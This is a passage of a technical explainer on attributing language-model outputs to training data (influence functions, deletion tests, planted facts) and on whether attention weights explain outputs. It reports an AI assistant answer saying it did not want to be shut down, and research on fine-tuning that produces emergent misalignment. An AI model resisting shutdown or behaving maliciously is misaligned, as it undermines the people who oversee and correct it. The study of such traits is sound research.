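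change in the answer's loss ≈ η × g_qᵀ × (I − ηH) × … × (I − ηH) × g_z

where I is the identity matrix, each H is the Hessian at its own step, and there is one bracket for each step after the deletion. The brackets describe how later training wears away the example's effect. In one dimension, with η = 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step leaves 80% of the effect, so after ten steps only 11% remains.

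Developers usually train language models with the optimiser AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW carries momentum from step to step and rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a formula derived for gradient descent doesn't match the updates made in training. Deng and colleagues rewrote the calculation for AdamW and applied it to models of up to a billion parameters, and the dattri-LLM team later ran it on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. SOURCE reduces computation by dividing the training run into segments and approximating each one as a whole.

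MAGIC differentiates through the entire run without these approximations. Working backwards requires the model's state at every step, and storing all of these states would take too much memory. *GUILD* (2026), a robotics paper that uses MAGIC, describes an algorithm called REPLAY that instead saves a few checkpoints and reruns training from the nearest earlier one when it needs a state in between. According to *MAGIC* (2025), differentiating a run of T steps takes T + T log T steps and memory for about log T states. For 1,000 steps, using base-2 logarithms, that is about 11,000 steps and ten saved states.

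The paper calls the result the exact influence function, but only the derivative is exact. Predicting the effect of removing an example still means extending a straight line from that derivative. In the three-point example, an exact derivative also predicts a shift of −0.42, not −0.50.

MAGIC needs a separate replay for every answer. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer replays, because it replays weighted combinations of answers and estimates the individual scores from the results. They tested it on a 92-million-parameter language model. The method is useful for studying hundreds of answers at once. Someone studying a single answer needs only one replay, and will find it harder to get the training code, the data order and enough computing power to repeat the run.

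### Estimates that avoid inverting the Hessian

Bayesian influence functions use many similar models instead of the single trained one. The method samples parameter settings near the trained values, favouring those with low training loss, and records the loss on the training example and on the answer at each setting. If the two losses rise and fall together, the example supported the answer. The score is the covariance of the two losses, so the method doesn't need an inverse Hessian.

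The three-point example shows why this works. If the sampled values of θ follow the usual bell curve for this problem, their mean is 1.5 and their variance is 1/6. The covariance between the third point's loss and the output at x = 2 is then 2 × (−2.5) × 1/6 = −0.83, the same value the influence function gave. In larger models the two values can differ, because the samples also reflect the shape of the loss away from the trained parameters. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the current limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data, and says that choosing the sampling settings is still an open problem.

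*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, which briefly trains one copy of the model on the answer and another against it. It then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. This relies on the hypothesis that influence is roughly mutual, so that if an example helped the model learn the answer, training on the answer will also change the model's loss on that example. DABGO computes only losses for the training examples, not gradients. But it ranks by the absolute size of the difference, so an example near the top may have made the answer less likely.

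The table lists a run on a large model for each method. Such a run shows that the method can be computed at that scale, but not that its scores are right.

| Method | Treatment of curvature | Main cost | A large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | One gradient per training example | 110 billion parameters, 512 sequences (Liu and colleagues) |
| TracIn | None | The same again at each checkpoint | 4 billion (Yu and colleagues) |
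| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | One or two fitting passes, then training gradients for each batch of answers | 52 billion (Grosse and colleagues); 110 billion in the speed test |
| Random projection (TRAK, LoGRA, LoRIF) | Estimated from compressed gradients | One gradient pass, then storage and loading | 70 billion, 3.8 million fine-tuning examples (Li and colleagues) |
| TrackStar | As above, adjusted for the set of questions | One gradient pass, then storage | 8 billion, full pretraining corpus (Chang and colleagues) |
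| SOURCE | Approximated for each segment of the run | Gradients and curvature at several checkpoints | 4 billion (Yu and colleagues) |
| AdamW-influence | Approximated at every step | A record of the whole run | 7 billion, 512 sequences (Liu and colleagues) |
| MAGIC | Exact, at every step | One replay of training per answer | 124 million (Liu and colleagues) |
| Bayesian influence functions | Replaced by sampling | Losses at many sampled parameter settings | About 3 billion (Kreer and colleagues) |
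| DABGO | One number per parameter | Two adjusted models, then two losses per training example | GPT-2 size (Berdoz and colleagues) |

For the 4-billion-parameter runs, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on invented facts so that they would know the true source of each answer. Their paper, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, mainly examines two choices that most papers make without discussing them.

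### Which quantity to attribute

The formula works for any number that varies smoothly with the parameters. Most studies use the loss on the whole answer, the sum or average of its token losses. This can be a poor choice for a long answer, because tokens the model gave low probability tend to count more. The gradient of a token's loss equals (1 − p) times the gradient of its negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the token. If the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.95 and the opening word "Certainly" 0.3, the factors are 0.05 and 0.7. All else being equal, "Certainly" then counts 14 times as much as the factual word "Austin", and the top-ranked documents may be ones that shaped the model's style.

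Yu and colleagues use log-odds gradients, which remove the factor. Removing it also matters on the training side, where a document stating that Austin is the capital of Texas may receive a low score because, by the end of training, the model predicts "Austin" there with near certainty and the loss gradient almost vanishes. For a one-token answer, the factor on the answer's side multiplies every document's score equally, so it cannot change the ranking. Any improvement in the ranking must therefore come from removing the factor on the training side.

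Sindlinger and colleagues narrow the question further by subtracting a document's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. Suppose a general article about Texas scores 0.6 for "Austin" and 0.5 for "Houston", while a list of state capitals scores 0.5 for "Austin" and 0.1 for "Houston". The article ranks first by influence on "Austin" alone, but the list ranks first by the difference, 0.4 to 0.1. Someone who asks why a model said "Austin" usually wants to know why it said "Austin" and not some other city, and the difference comes closer to measuring that. The result depends on which wrong answer the analyst picks, so a published trace should name that answer.

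Researchers can also estimate which training examples contributed to an internal concept, such as how strongly the model represents Texas while reading "Dallas". Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Kowal and colleagues (2026) in which loss-based scores found examples related to generic concepts in a query, while scores for a particular concept found the trait of interest more directly. A concept score links training text to the representation but doesn't show whether the answer depended on that representation.

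### Scores for tokens and scores for documents

A document's gradient is the sum of contributions from its token positions, so its influence score can also be split by token position. Grosse and colleagues use this to colour the influential parts of a training sequence. With K-FAC or EK-FAC, they can also split the score by layer.

These colours are easy to misread. Each position's score comes from predicting the next token, so when "President George Washington" matters because of the word "George", the highlight falls on "President". Each position's gradient also carries information from the rest of the text, so a high score does not show what deleting that token would do. Grosse and colleagues found the token-by-token scores useful for locating the relevant passage, but learned little from whether individual tokens scored positive or negative.

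Combining the token scores into one number raises a problem that Yu and colleagues call dilution. For example, if three tokens in a 200-token document state the relevant fact and score 1 each, while the rest score 0, the document averages 0.015. A document that scores 0.02 on every token ranks above it without ever stating the fact. Averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens gives 0.3 for the first and 0.02 for the second. In their tests with invented facts, this change and the log-odds gradients together recovered far more of the true sources.

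The ordinary score estimates the effect of removing the whole document, including any parts that counted against the answer. The top-token score leaves those parts out, so it is better for finding the sentence from which the model learned a fact than for predicting the effect of removing the document.

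## How accurate influence estimates are

An influence score can mispredict how deleting a training document would change the answer, or it can rank the document from which the model learned a fact below others that had little to do with it. Nobody has a true list of causes for any answer from a large model, so researchers have to check the scores in other ways. The best check is to delete the top-ranked documents and retrain the model. Researchers also compare the scores with the behavior of models trained on random parts of the data, or plant facts whose sources they know. The weakest check is a proxy task, which tests only whether the top-ranked examples are of the expected kind.

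### Deleting the top-ranked documents

Deleting any large block of training text makes a model somewhat worse, so this test needs a control that deletes the same amount of text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested 15 points of English grammar this way. They trained five small models of about 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They measured what a model had learned by counting how often it gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself".

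For each grammar point, researchers ranked the training sentences with EK-FAC, deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the construction, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. For all 15 grammar points in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after deleting 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting sentences chosen by keyword also lowered accuracy less than deleting those chosen with EK-FAC. Each EK-FAC deletion lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on the grammar point it targeted and 0.3 points on the others.

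This is good evidence that the scores pick out text that matters. However, it concerns the combined effect of 60,000 sentences on average accuracy across many test pairs. The results would look the same even if the highest-ranked sentence had no measurable effect of its own.

Yu and colleagues ran a deletion test on facts, using the existing FTRACE-TREX benchmark. At the largest deletion they tried, factual accuracy fell by 30% when they used EK-FAC's ranking, 8% when they used TRAK's and 7% when they ranked by plain gradient similarity. They averaged each figure over eight retraining runs.

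Predicting the effect of a single example is harder. Deng and colleagues measured the true effect of leaving one example out of one training step and compared it with their AdamW estimate. They used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between the lowest and highest learning rates they tried, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on GPT-2 and from 0.67 to 0.28 on Llama 3.2-1B. The formula that assumes plain gradient descent did worse in every case. Higher learning rates mean larger training steps, which make the straight-line approximation less accurate, and the errors build up over the steps that follow. The accuracy of a trace therefore depends partly on settings that the developer chose for other reasons.

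### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) replaces one targeted deletion with many random ones. The researcher trains a large number of models, each on a random subset of the data, often half of it. Adding up the influence scores of the documents in a subset gives a prediction of how strongly the model trained on that subset will favour the answer:

LDS = rank correlation between (sum of scores in each subset) and (output of the model trained on that subset)

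Suppose documents A, B, C and D have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for the answer "Austin". Adding the scores in each subset gives predictions of 0.7 for AB, 0.5 for AC, 0.3 for BD and 0.1 for CD. If models retrained on those subsets give "Austin" log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.6, −0.5 and −1.1, respectively, the predicted order is right except that AC and BD are swapped, and the LDS is 0.8. Researchers usually average the LDS over many answers.

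A high LDS means that the scores are right on average over the whole dataset. It is weaker evidence about the ten documents at the top of a list, which are the ones a person tracing an answer will read, because a random half of the data leaves out all ten only about once in a thousand times. According to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), computing an LDS also takes hundreds of retraining runs, which researchers have managed for smaller language models but cannot feasibly do for much larger ones. An LDS quoted in support of a method therefore probably measures its accuracy on a fairly small model.

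### Removing an ability from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which retraining establishes the right answer before anyone looks at the influence scores. It has four steps:

1. Find every training sentence that shows a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or the two entities in a fact.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences.
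3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on those questions, and count how many of the top ten show the property.

The models were GPT-2-style, and the largest training corpus had 5.6 billion tokens. The filtering worked for most of the grammar. Words such as "anymore" need a negative context, so "I'm not playing anymore" is grammatical and "I'm playing anymore" is not. The largest model's accuracy on such pairs fell from 86% to 54% after filtering, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

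Facts were much harder to remove. The team trained a model on Wikipedia and tested 3,221 facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, occurred together at least ten times. Filtering out sentences that named both entities lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model failed on 261 of those but still answered about 400 correctly. The filter may have missed some mentions, or the model may have worked out the answers from other evidence. Either way, the removed sentences were not the only support for most of the facts the full model answered correctly.

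On the questions that passed the third step, influence scores did well for some grammar and poorly for facts. For sentences with "there" ("There are few cars" is grammatical, but "There are all cars" is not), up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training examples showed the property. The best figure was 51% for both question formation and words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the best figure was 35% on a corpus of freely licensed text and 26% on Wikipedia.

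K-FAC did best on all four grammar points and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the worst. BM25 keyword search got 100% on reflexive pronouns, which are easy to search for. It matched the best influence method on question formation and did worse on everything else. Its poor result on facts is partly due to the test, because ranking sentences by the difference between the right and the wrong answer cancels out the shared words and leaves only the name of the answer to search for.

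With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ten sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two entities, for example Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. In the same lists, 22% of the sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

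Some of these may not be mistakes, because a sentence that mentions only Paris may still make "Paris" a likelier answer to any question about capitals. The researchers also counted such a sentence as a miss even where their filter had removed it, as it did for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions. On the other hand, they searched a sample of 5 million sentences plus the sentences relevant to each fact, and a search of the full corpus would have included many more wrong candidates.

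Influence estimates are not obviously more accurate for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found the documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. They also cite Chang and colleagues' finding that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving text that states the fact. Most of the top results from an influence search on a factual answer will therefore probably not contain the fact.

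### Planting facts with known sources

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem of alternative evidence by using invented facts. Some were about made-up functions that always return the same value, and others were rules for sorting objects into queues. They measured recall. If 50 documents state a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that appear in the method's top 50.

With one document per function, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per function, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. The researchers also added distractors, which had the same format as the test question but concerned an irrelevant function. TRAK's recall then fell to nearly zero however many documents stated the fact, and EK-FAC's fell too. No other gradient-based method exceeded 0.35 on the functions, and no gradient-based method, including TRAK and EK-FAC,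 exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. BM25 did well throughout because the made-up names gave it distinctive words to search for.

These results are discouraging because real facts usually appear in many documents and real corpora are full of text that resembles the question. But Yu and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by using log-odds gradients and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 facts, 50 documents for each and an equal number of distractors, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01, no better than picking documents at random. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, and the two together achieved 1.00. Averaged over all settings, the combination improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

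The improvement also appeared in the deletion test on FTRACE-TREX, which makes it more convincing. With both changes, the fall in accuracy after deletion grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity. For TRAK, log-odds gradients alone increased it from 8% to 40%. Restricting the score to the top tokens changed the results of this test by at most six points in either direction. The best number of tokens also varied between tasks, and an analyst studying a real answer has no known sources to help choose it. All the answers in the planted-fact tests were one token long, so it is unknown how well the changes work on a paragraph.

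### Proxy tasks

The most pessimistic results come from tests that do not measure the effect of any particular document. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on datasets with labelled categories, then checked whether the top-ranked training example for an output belonged to the same category as the output. They compared three influence methods with a simple alternative that ranks examples by the similarity of the model's internal vectors. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was in the right category for Llama2-7b. The figures for random choice assume equal-sized categories, except in the first two rows.

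| Category to match | Random choice | Influence methods | Vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half the data | 50% | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 8% | 0.1–7% | 98% |
| Emotion, 5 classes | 20% | 27–33% | 89% |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 10% | 14–39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 classes | 10% | 98–99% | 100% |

In the second row, influence methods did worse than chance, so something systematically biased them toward benign examples. For an output about insider trading, they ranked examples about recycling paper and linear regression first. Vector similarity also missed many harmful examples, which the table doesn't show. Its top-ranked example was nearly always harmful, but its top 20 contained only about half of the 20 harmful examples for Llama2-7b and 16% of them for Mistral-7b.

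Jiao and colleagues built a benchmark of proxy tasks that involve selecting data, detecting toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines such as an ordinary classifier sometimes did as well as attribution. When they added safe refusals of harmful requests to the training data, attribution methods became much worse at picking out the unsafe examples, which the refusals resemble. For the fact-tracing task, they replaced names in the documents, for instance Microsoft with Google, because BM25 can succeed on the usual tests by matching words.

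### Why the verdicts differ

Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings, while Dai and colleagues found that they work on every grammar point tested. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as a correct result. Li and colleagues assumed that the examples with the most influence on a harmful output would be harmful themselves. Dai and colleagues deleted the most influential examples and measured the effect. In their rankings, sentences containing the construction being tested made up less than 19% of the top 60,000 for 14 of the 15 grammar points, and 34% for the other. Judged by category, all the rest would have been errors, yet deleting them damaged the model. For the five grammar points with enough examples to compare, it did more damage than deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the construction.

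Category labels do not fully explain the influence methods' poor results, though. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. On the emotion and sentence-transformation tasks, models trained on examples chosen by vector similarity were more accurate than those trained on examples chosen by influence methods. This tests whether a method can choose useful training data, which is different from finding what caused an output, but the result still counts against the influence methods.

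The teams also used different estimators. Li and colleagues used gradient similarity and two approximations of the curvature, and applied them to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC on models trained from scratch, and scaled the scores to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. A few benign examples may have topped the lists in the harmful-data test because its scores were not scaled this way.

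Dai and colleagues also retrained with the same starting parameters and data order as the original run, so the deletion was nearly the only difference. The replay method MAGIC has the same advantage, because it calculates how the outcome of one particular run would change. Sindlinger and colleagues say that methods of this type may agree more closely with leave-one-out retraining, but left them out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many questions.

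The deletion results are better evidence on whether influence scores carry causal information, and they indicate that the scores do. Li and colleagues' results are still a good reason not to run a low-compute estimator on a fine-tuned model and trust the top-ranked item. Vector similarity is not a safe replacement either. It matched categories almost perfectly in Li and colleagues' tests, but it was weak in all of Yu and colleagues' tests, which required finding the documents behind one particular fact.

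An analyst's choice of method can also determine which documents rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth ran 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026). Rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with rankings from text embeddings. Even gradient similarity and the full influence function, which differ only in the curvature correction, had negligible rank correlation over all the documents, although they agreed more often about which of two documents mattered more. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A published trace is more credible if the analyst chose the method beforehand, or if methods of different types rank the same document near the top.

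### Where the errors come from

Some of the error arises because the formula makes assumptions that don't hold for language models. Bae and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Grosse and colleagues, split the error into five parts and found that three dominated. All three resulted from unfinished training and from the many parameter settings that fit the data about equally well. The scores instead approximate the effect of a little further training on the finished model, which is called the proximal Bregman response function.

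Grosse and colleagues therefore tested EK-FAC against this function instead of against retraining. On a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC did about as well as a much slower iterative method and better than gradient similarity. They say they did not examine how well the function captures the effects of training that people care about. Their test checks the calculation but does not show whether deleting a document before training would have the predicted effect.

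The curvature correction can also have no effect. Li and colleagues argue that in LoRA fine-tuning the loss is flat in most directions, so the damping constant outweighs the measured curvature and the method reduces to gradient similarity. This fits their results, in which methods with and without a curvature correction often scored about the same. Their other explanation, that parameter changes do not track behaviour, is less persuasive because it relies only on the size of those changes. They found that fine-tuning on harmful data and on benign data moved the parameters by the same distance, although only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. An influence score also depends on the direction of the change, and two equally long steps in different directions can have completely different effects.

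Randomness in training makes the true effect of one document hard to define and harder to estimate. Two training runs on identical data produce different models if the starting parameters or the order of the data differ. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) as finding that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to these differences. Suppose that deleting a web page lowers the log-probability of "Austin" by 0.01, while the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Distinguishing this effect from the noise would take about 3,200 training runs with the page and 3,200 without it. Fixing the starting parameters and data order removes most of the noise, but the result then applies only to that run, and the page might have mattered more or less in another.

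Redundancy is a more serious problem for anyone looking for the source of a well-known fact. If two documents state the same fact, deleting either one leaves the other to teach it, so each has a leave-one-out effect near zero. A model with one parameter θ illustrates this. Let it give the fact a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let training minimise the total loss on the documents that state the fact, plus a small penalty of 0.005θ² that stops θ from growing forever. The results are:

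| Documents stating the fact | Probability of the fact |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 96.6% |
| 0 | 50% |

Deleting one of the two documents that state the fact lowers the fact's log-probability by 0.014, and deleting both lowers it by 0.67. The influence formula estimates a fall of only 0.008 for each document, because the model already predicts the fact so confidently that each document's gradient is small. Adding the two estimates gives 0.016, about a fortieth of the true joint effect. An analyst who looked only at individual scores would conclude that neither document mattered, even though the model learned the fact entirely from these two. Grouping the documents that state the fact and deleting them together avoids this error.

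Influence estimates for large models are consistent with answers that depend on many documents, and they give no evidence that a typical answer comes from one. Grosse and colleagues use a scale on which a score of 1 means that adding another copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1. For the eight answers whose scores they plotted from a 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence reached 1 and scores above 0.1 were rare. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Redundancy may have made these estimates too low.

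### Tracing unwanted traits

A single answer is a poor starting point for finding out why a model has a bad trait, such as flattering its users, because the answer contains much besides the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a violent answer to a question about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence scores for that answer led to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Scores for the trait itself, which the paper represents as a direction in the model's activations, led to examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

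The method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on four datasets that were each half normal and half bad material, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Narrow training of this sort can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another language model rated how "evil" the answers were from 0 to 100. Deleting the examples the method ranked highest and retraining lowered the rating substantially. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples that the method scored highest could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 with the full dataset and roughly ten times higher with the selected examples.

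It is less clear how much better the new method is than ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues report that it did better on all four datasets, but in their abstract they claim only comparable performance. A faster shortcut measures how closely each example's activations align with the trait direction. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of about 1,160 seconds. The shortcut worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed entirely when the data was different, as with flawed solutions to maths problems.

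The researchers also tried a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised the "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the shortcut ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. This is useful for cleaning a dataset, though all the ratings were near the bottom of the scale. The result is also about a trait measured over many answers and does not identify the source of any one answer.

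### Shared words or shared meaning

When Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, they found that influential text was related by surface features in models of some sizes and by meaning in others. Sindlinger and colleagues later summarised the finding as a signal driven by surface features instead of meaning, while other papers cite it as evidence that influential text is related in meaning.

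In one of the traced answers, an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings of words with the answer but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and contained the word "existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential sequences had few words in common with the answer but similar themes. The first was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks the crew why they cannot stay, and another was about a man close to death in a desert. Even the large models were still sensitive to order, since a training sequence had almost no influence if it mentioned the content of the answer before that of the prompt.

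These lists are weaker evidence than people often assume, though they were an important advance. Grosse and colleagues judged how the texts were related by reading them, and did not retrain the model without the sequences. They also left out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from one or two tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and they could not say whether such sequences were errors or real influences. Yu and colleagues later found that the evidence for a fact can be in a handful of tokens, which makes that exclusion look riskier than it did at the time. The assistant that gave the answer also ran on a larger, fine-tuned model. The rankings show which text made smaller pretrained models more likely to produce the same words, and Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far this applied to the assistant.

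## Attention weights and which parts of the prompt mattered

Someone who pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks about the notice period usually wants to know which clause the answer came from. Software can display the model's attention weights as highlighting over the prompt. The answer doesn't always depend on the most highlighted words, even though the highlighting often looks convincing.

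### Why a weight is not a contribution

At the current position, an attention head computes a query vector, q. For every position i up to the current one, it also computes a key vector, kᵢ, and a value vector, vᵢ. It then calculates:

scoreᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

weightᵢ = e^(scoreᵢ) / (sum of e^(score) over all positions)

output = sum of weightᵢ × vᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in each key. The head multiplies the output by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and researchers can trace this further back with a method from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. An attention map doesn't show the values, which determine what information the head moves.

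Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.2 and 0, which give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5 after multiplication by the fixed matrix, the head adds a vector of length 0.09 from the first token and one of length 0.5 from the second. An attention map would colour the first token nine times as strongly, although the vector from the second is over five times as long. Direction also matters, because even a long vector has no direct effect on the choice between "Austin" and "Houston" if it is at right angles to the difference between the stored vectors for those two tokens.

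After the first few layers, the vector at a position also no longer represents only that position's token, because earlier heads have added information from other tokens. In "Dallas is a big city. Its state capital is", an early head could copy information about Dallas to the position of "Its". If a later head gets the information from there, the attention map for that later head would highlight "Its" but not "Dallas".

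Some tokens receive a lot of attention weight but have little effect. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, and models often put the surplus on the first few tokens of the text, regardless of what those tokens are. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Dangal and Shakya (2026) found one while measuring how attention falls with distance in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. The average weight dropped steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off. But at a distance of exactly 100 tokens, where their sampling could include the first token of the text, it rose to 3.7 times its level at 5 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B and 2.6 times in OPT-1.3B.

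A model also has many attention heads, which often attend to different words. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 and Llama-3.2-1B has 512. Averaging their weights mixes useful heads with irrelevant ones. Analysts could instead pick the head with the most sensible-looking map, but looking plausible doesn't show that the head affected the answer.

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout (2020) addresses one of these problems, the mixing of information between positions. It averages the heads in each layer, counts half of each position's vector as carried over unchanged, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Suppose the last layer gives a weight of 0.9 to token B and 0.1 to token A, while in the layer below B gave 0.8 to A and 0.2 to itself. Rollout gives B 0.27 and A 0.23, because much of what B held had come from A. The remaining 0.5 stays at the current position. Walker and Ewetz (2025),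 in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, note that rollout assumes information is conserved across layers. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the MLPs.

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives the correct contributions, 0.09 and 0.5. They found that the language model BERT put a lot of weight on separator tokens whose vectors were short, so those tokens contributed little. Norm-weighting corrects for attention sinks within a layer, but not for the mixing of information in earlier layers.

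### The dispute over small classifiers

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace studied small classifiers in which a recurrent network processed a text, a single attention layer took a weighted average over the positions, and an output layer predicted a label, such as whether a film review was positive. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarises their two main findings: the attention weights did not correlate well with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and Jain and Wallace could often change the weights a lot without much effect on the output.

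The second result can arise because a recurrent network passes information along the text, so every position may end up with similar information about the whole review. If three positions hold evidence of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for "positive", any set of attention weights gives a weighted average between 1.9 and 2.1. Moving all the weight from "wonderful" to "the" then changes the total by at most 0.2, and the answer stays "positive". This is a good reason not to trust a map that highlights "wonderful", but the weights would matter if the positions held different information.

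Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, so attention carried some information about importance, but gradients predicted the effects better.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A model's attention is trained together with its other parts, so the model would not have produced a set of weights invented for one text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This was possible to some extent, but the alternative weights were less useful than the original ones when transferred to a simpler classifier. They also found that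 on some datasets a model with equal weights everywhere did almost as well as one with learned weights, so those datasets cannot show whether attention explains anything.

The results are compatible. Together they show that an attention map can misidentify which parts of a particular text mattered, even if attention is informative on average. This is a problem for someone tracing a single answer, who has only one text to examine. The results are weaker evidence about current language models, which have hundreds of heads over many layers and generate long answers.

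### Newer tests on language models

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a bonus to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the heads converted scores to weights. The largest bonus raised the average attention on those tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B.

GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement in their use of earlier text. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly worse beyond that, so the net effect was about zero. Llama-3.2-3B did worse, but the researchers ran it with only two random seeds and call the result preliminary.

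Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a computation without causing it, and that function words matter because of the information in their vectors. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Inserting commas at clause boundaries gives the model new positions to compute with, and it damaged GPT-2's later predictions about a quarter as much as inserting random words did.

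The attention experiment is weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so the bonus may have had little effect at longer distances. The increase was also small in absolute terms, from an average weight of 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B. They also boosted a class of words chosen in advance. Extra attention to commas could be useless even if the words a model already attends to most do matter.

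They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. Their main comparison seems to contradict this, because the model that kept more of its attention at long range also retrieved more. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B kept 18% of its short-range attention and ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, while Llama-3.2-1B kept 10% and did so in 58.5%. Better evidence for their claim is that both models improved as the distance grew and attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

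*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested attention rankings more directly. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, removed the rest and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty input scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty input, or 79% of the original 0.28 difference. If those two words preserve more of the prediction than 46 of the 50 random sets do, their win rate is 92%.

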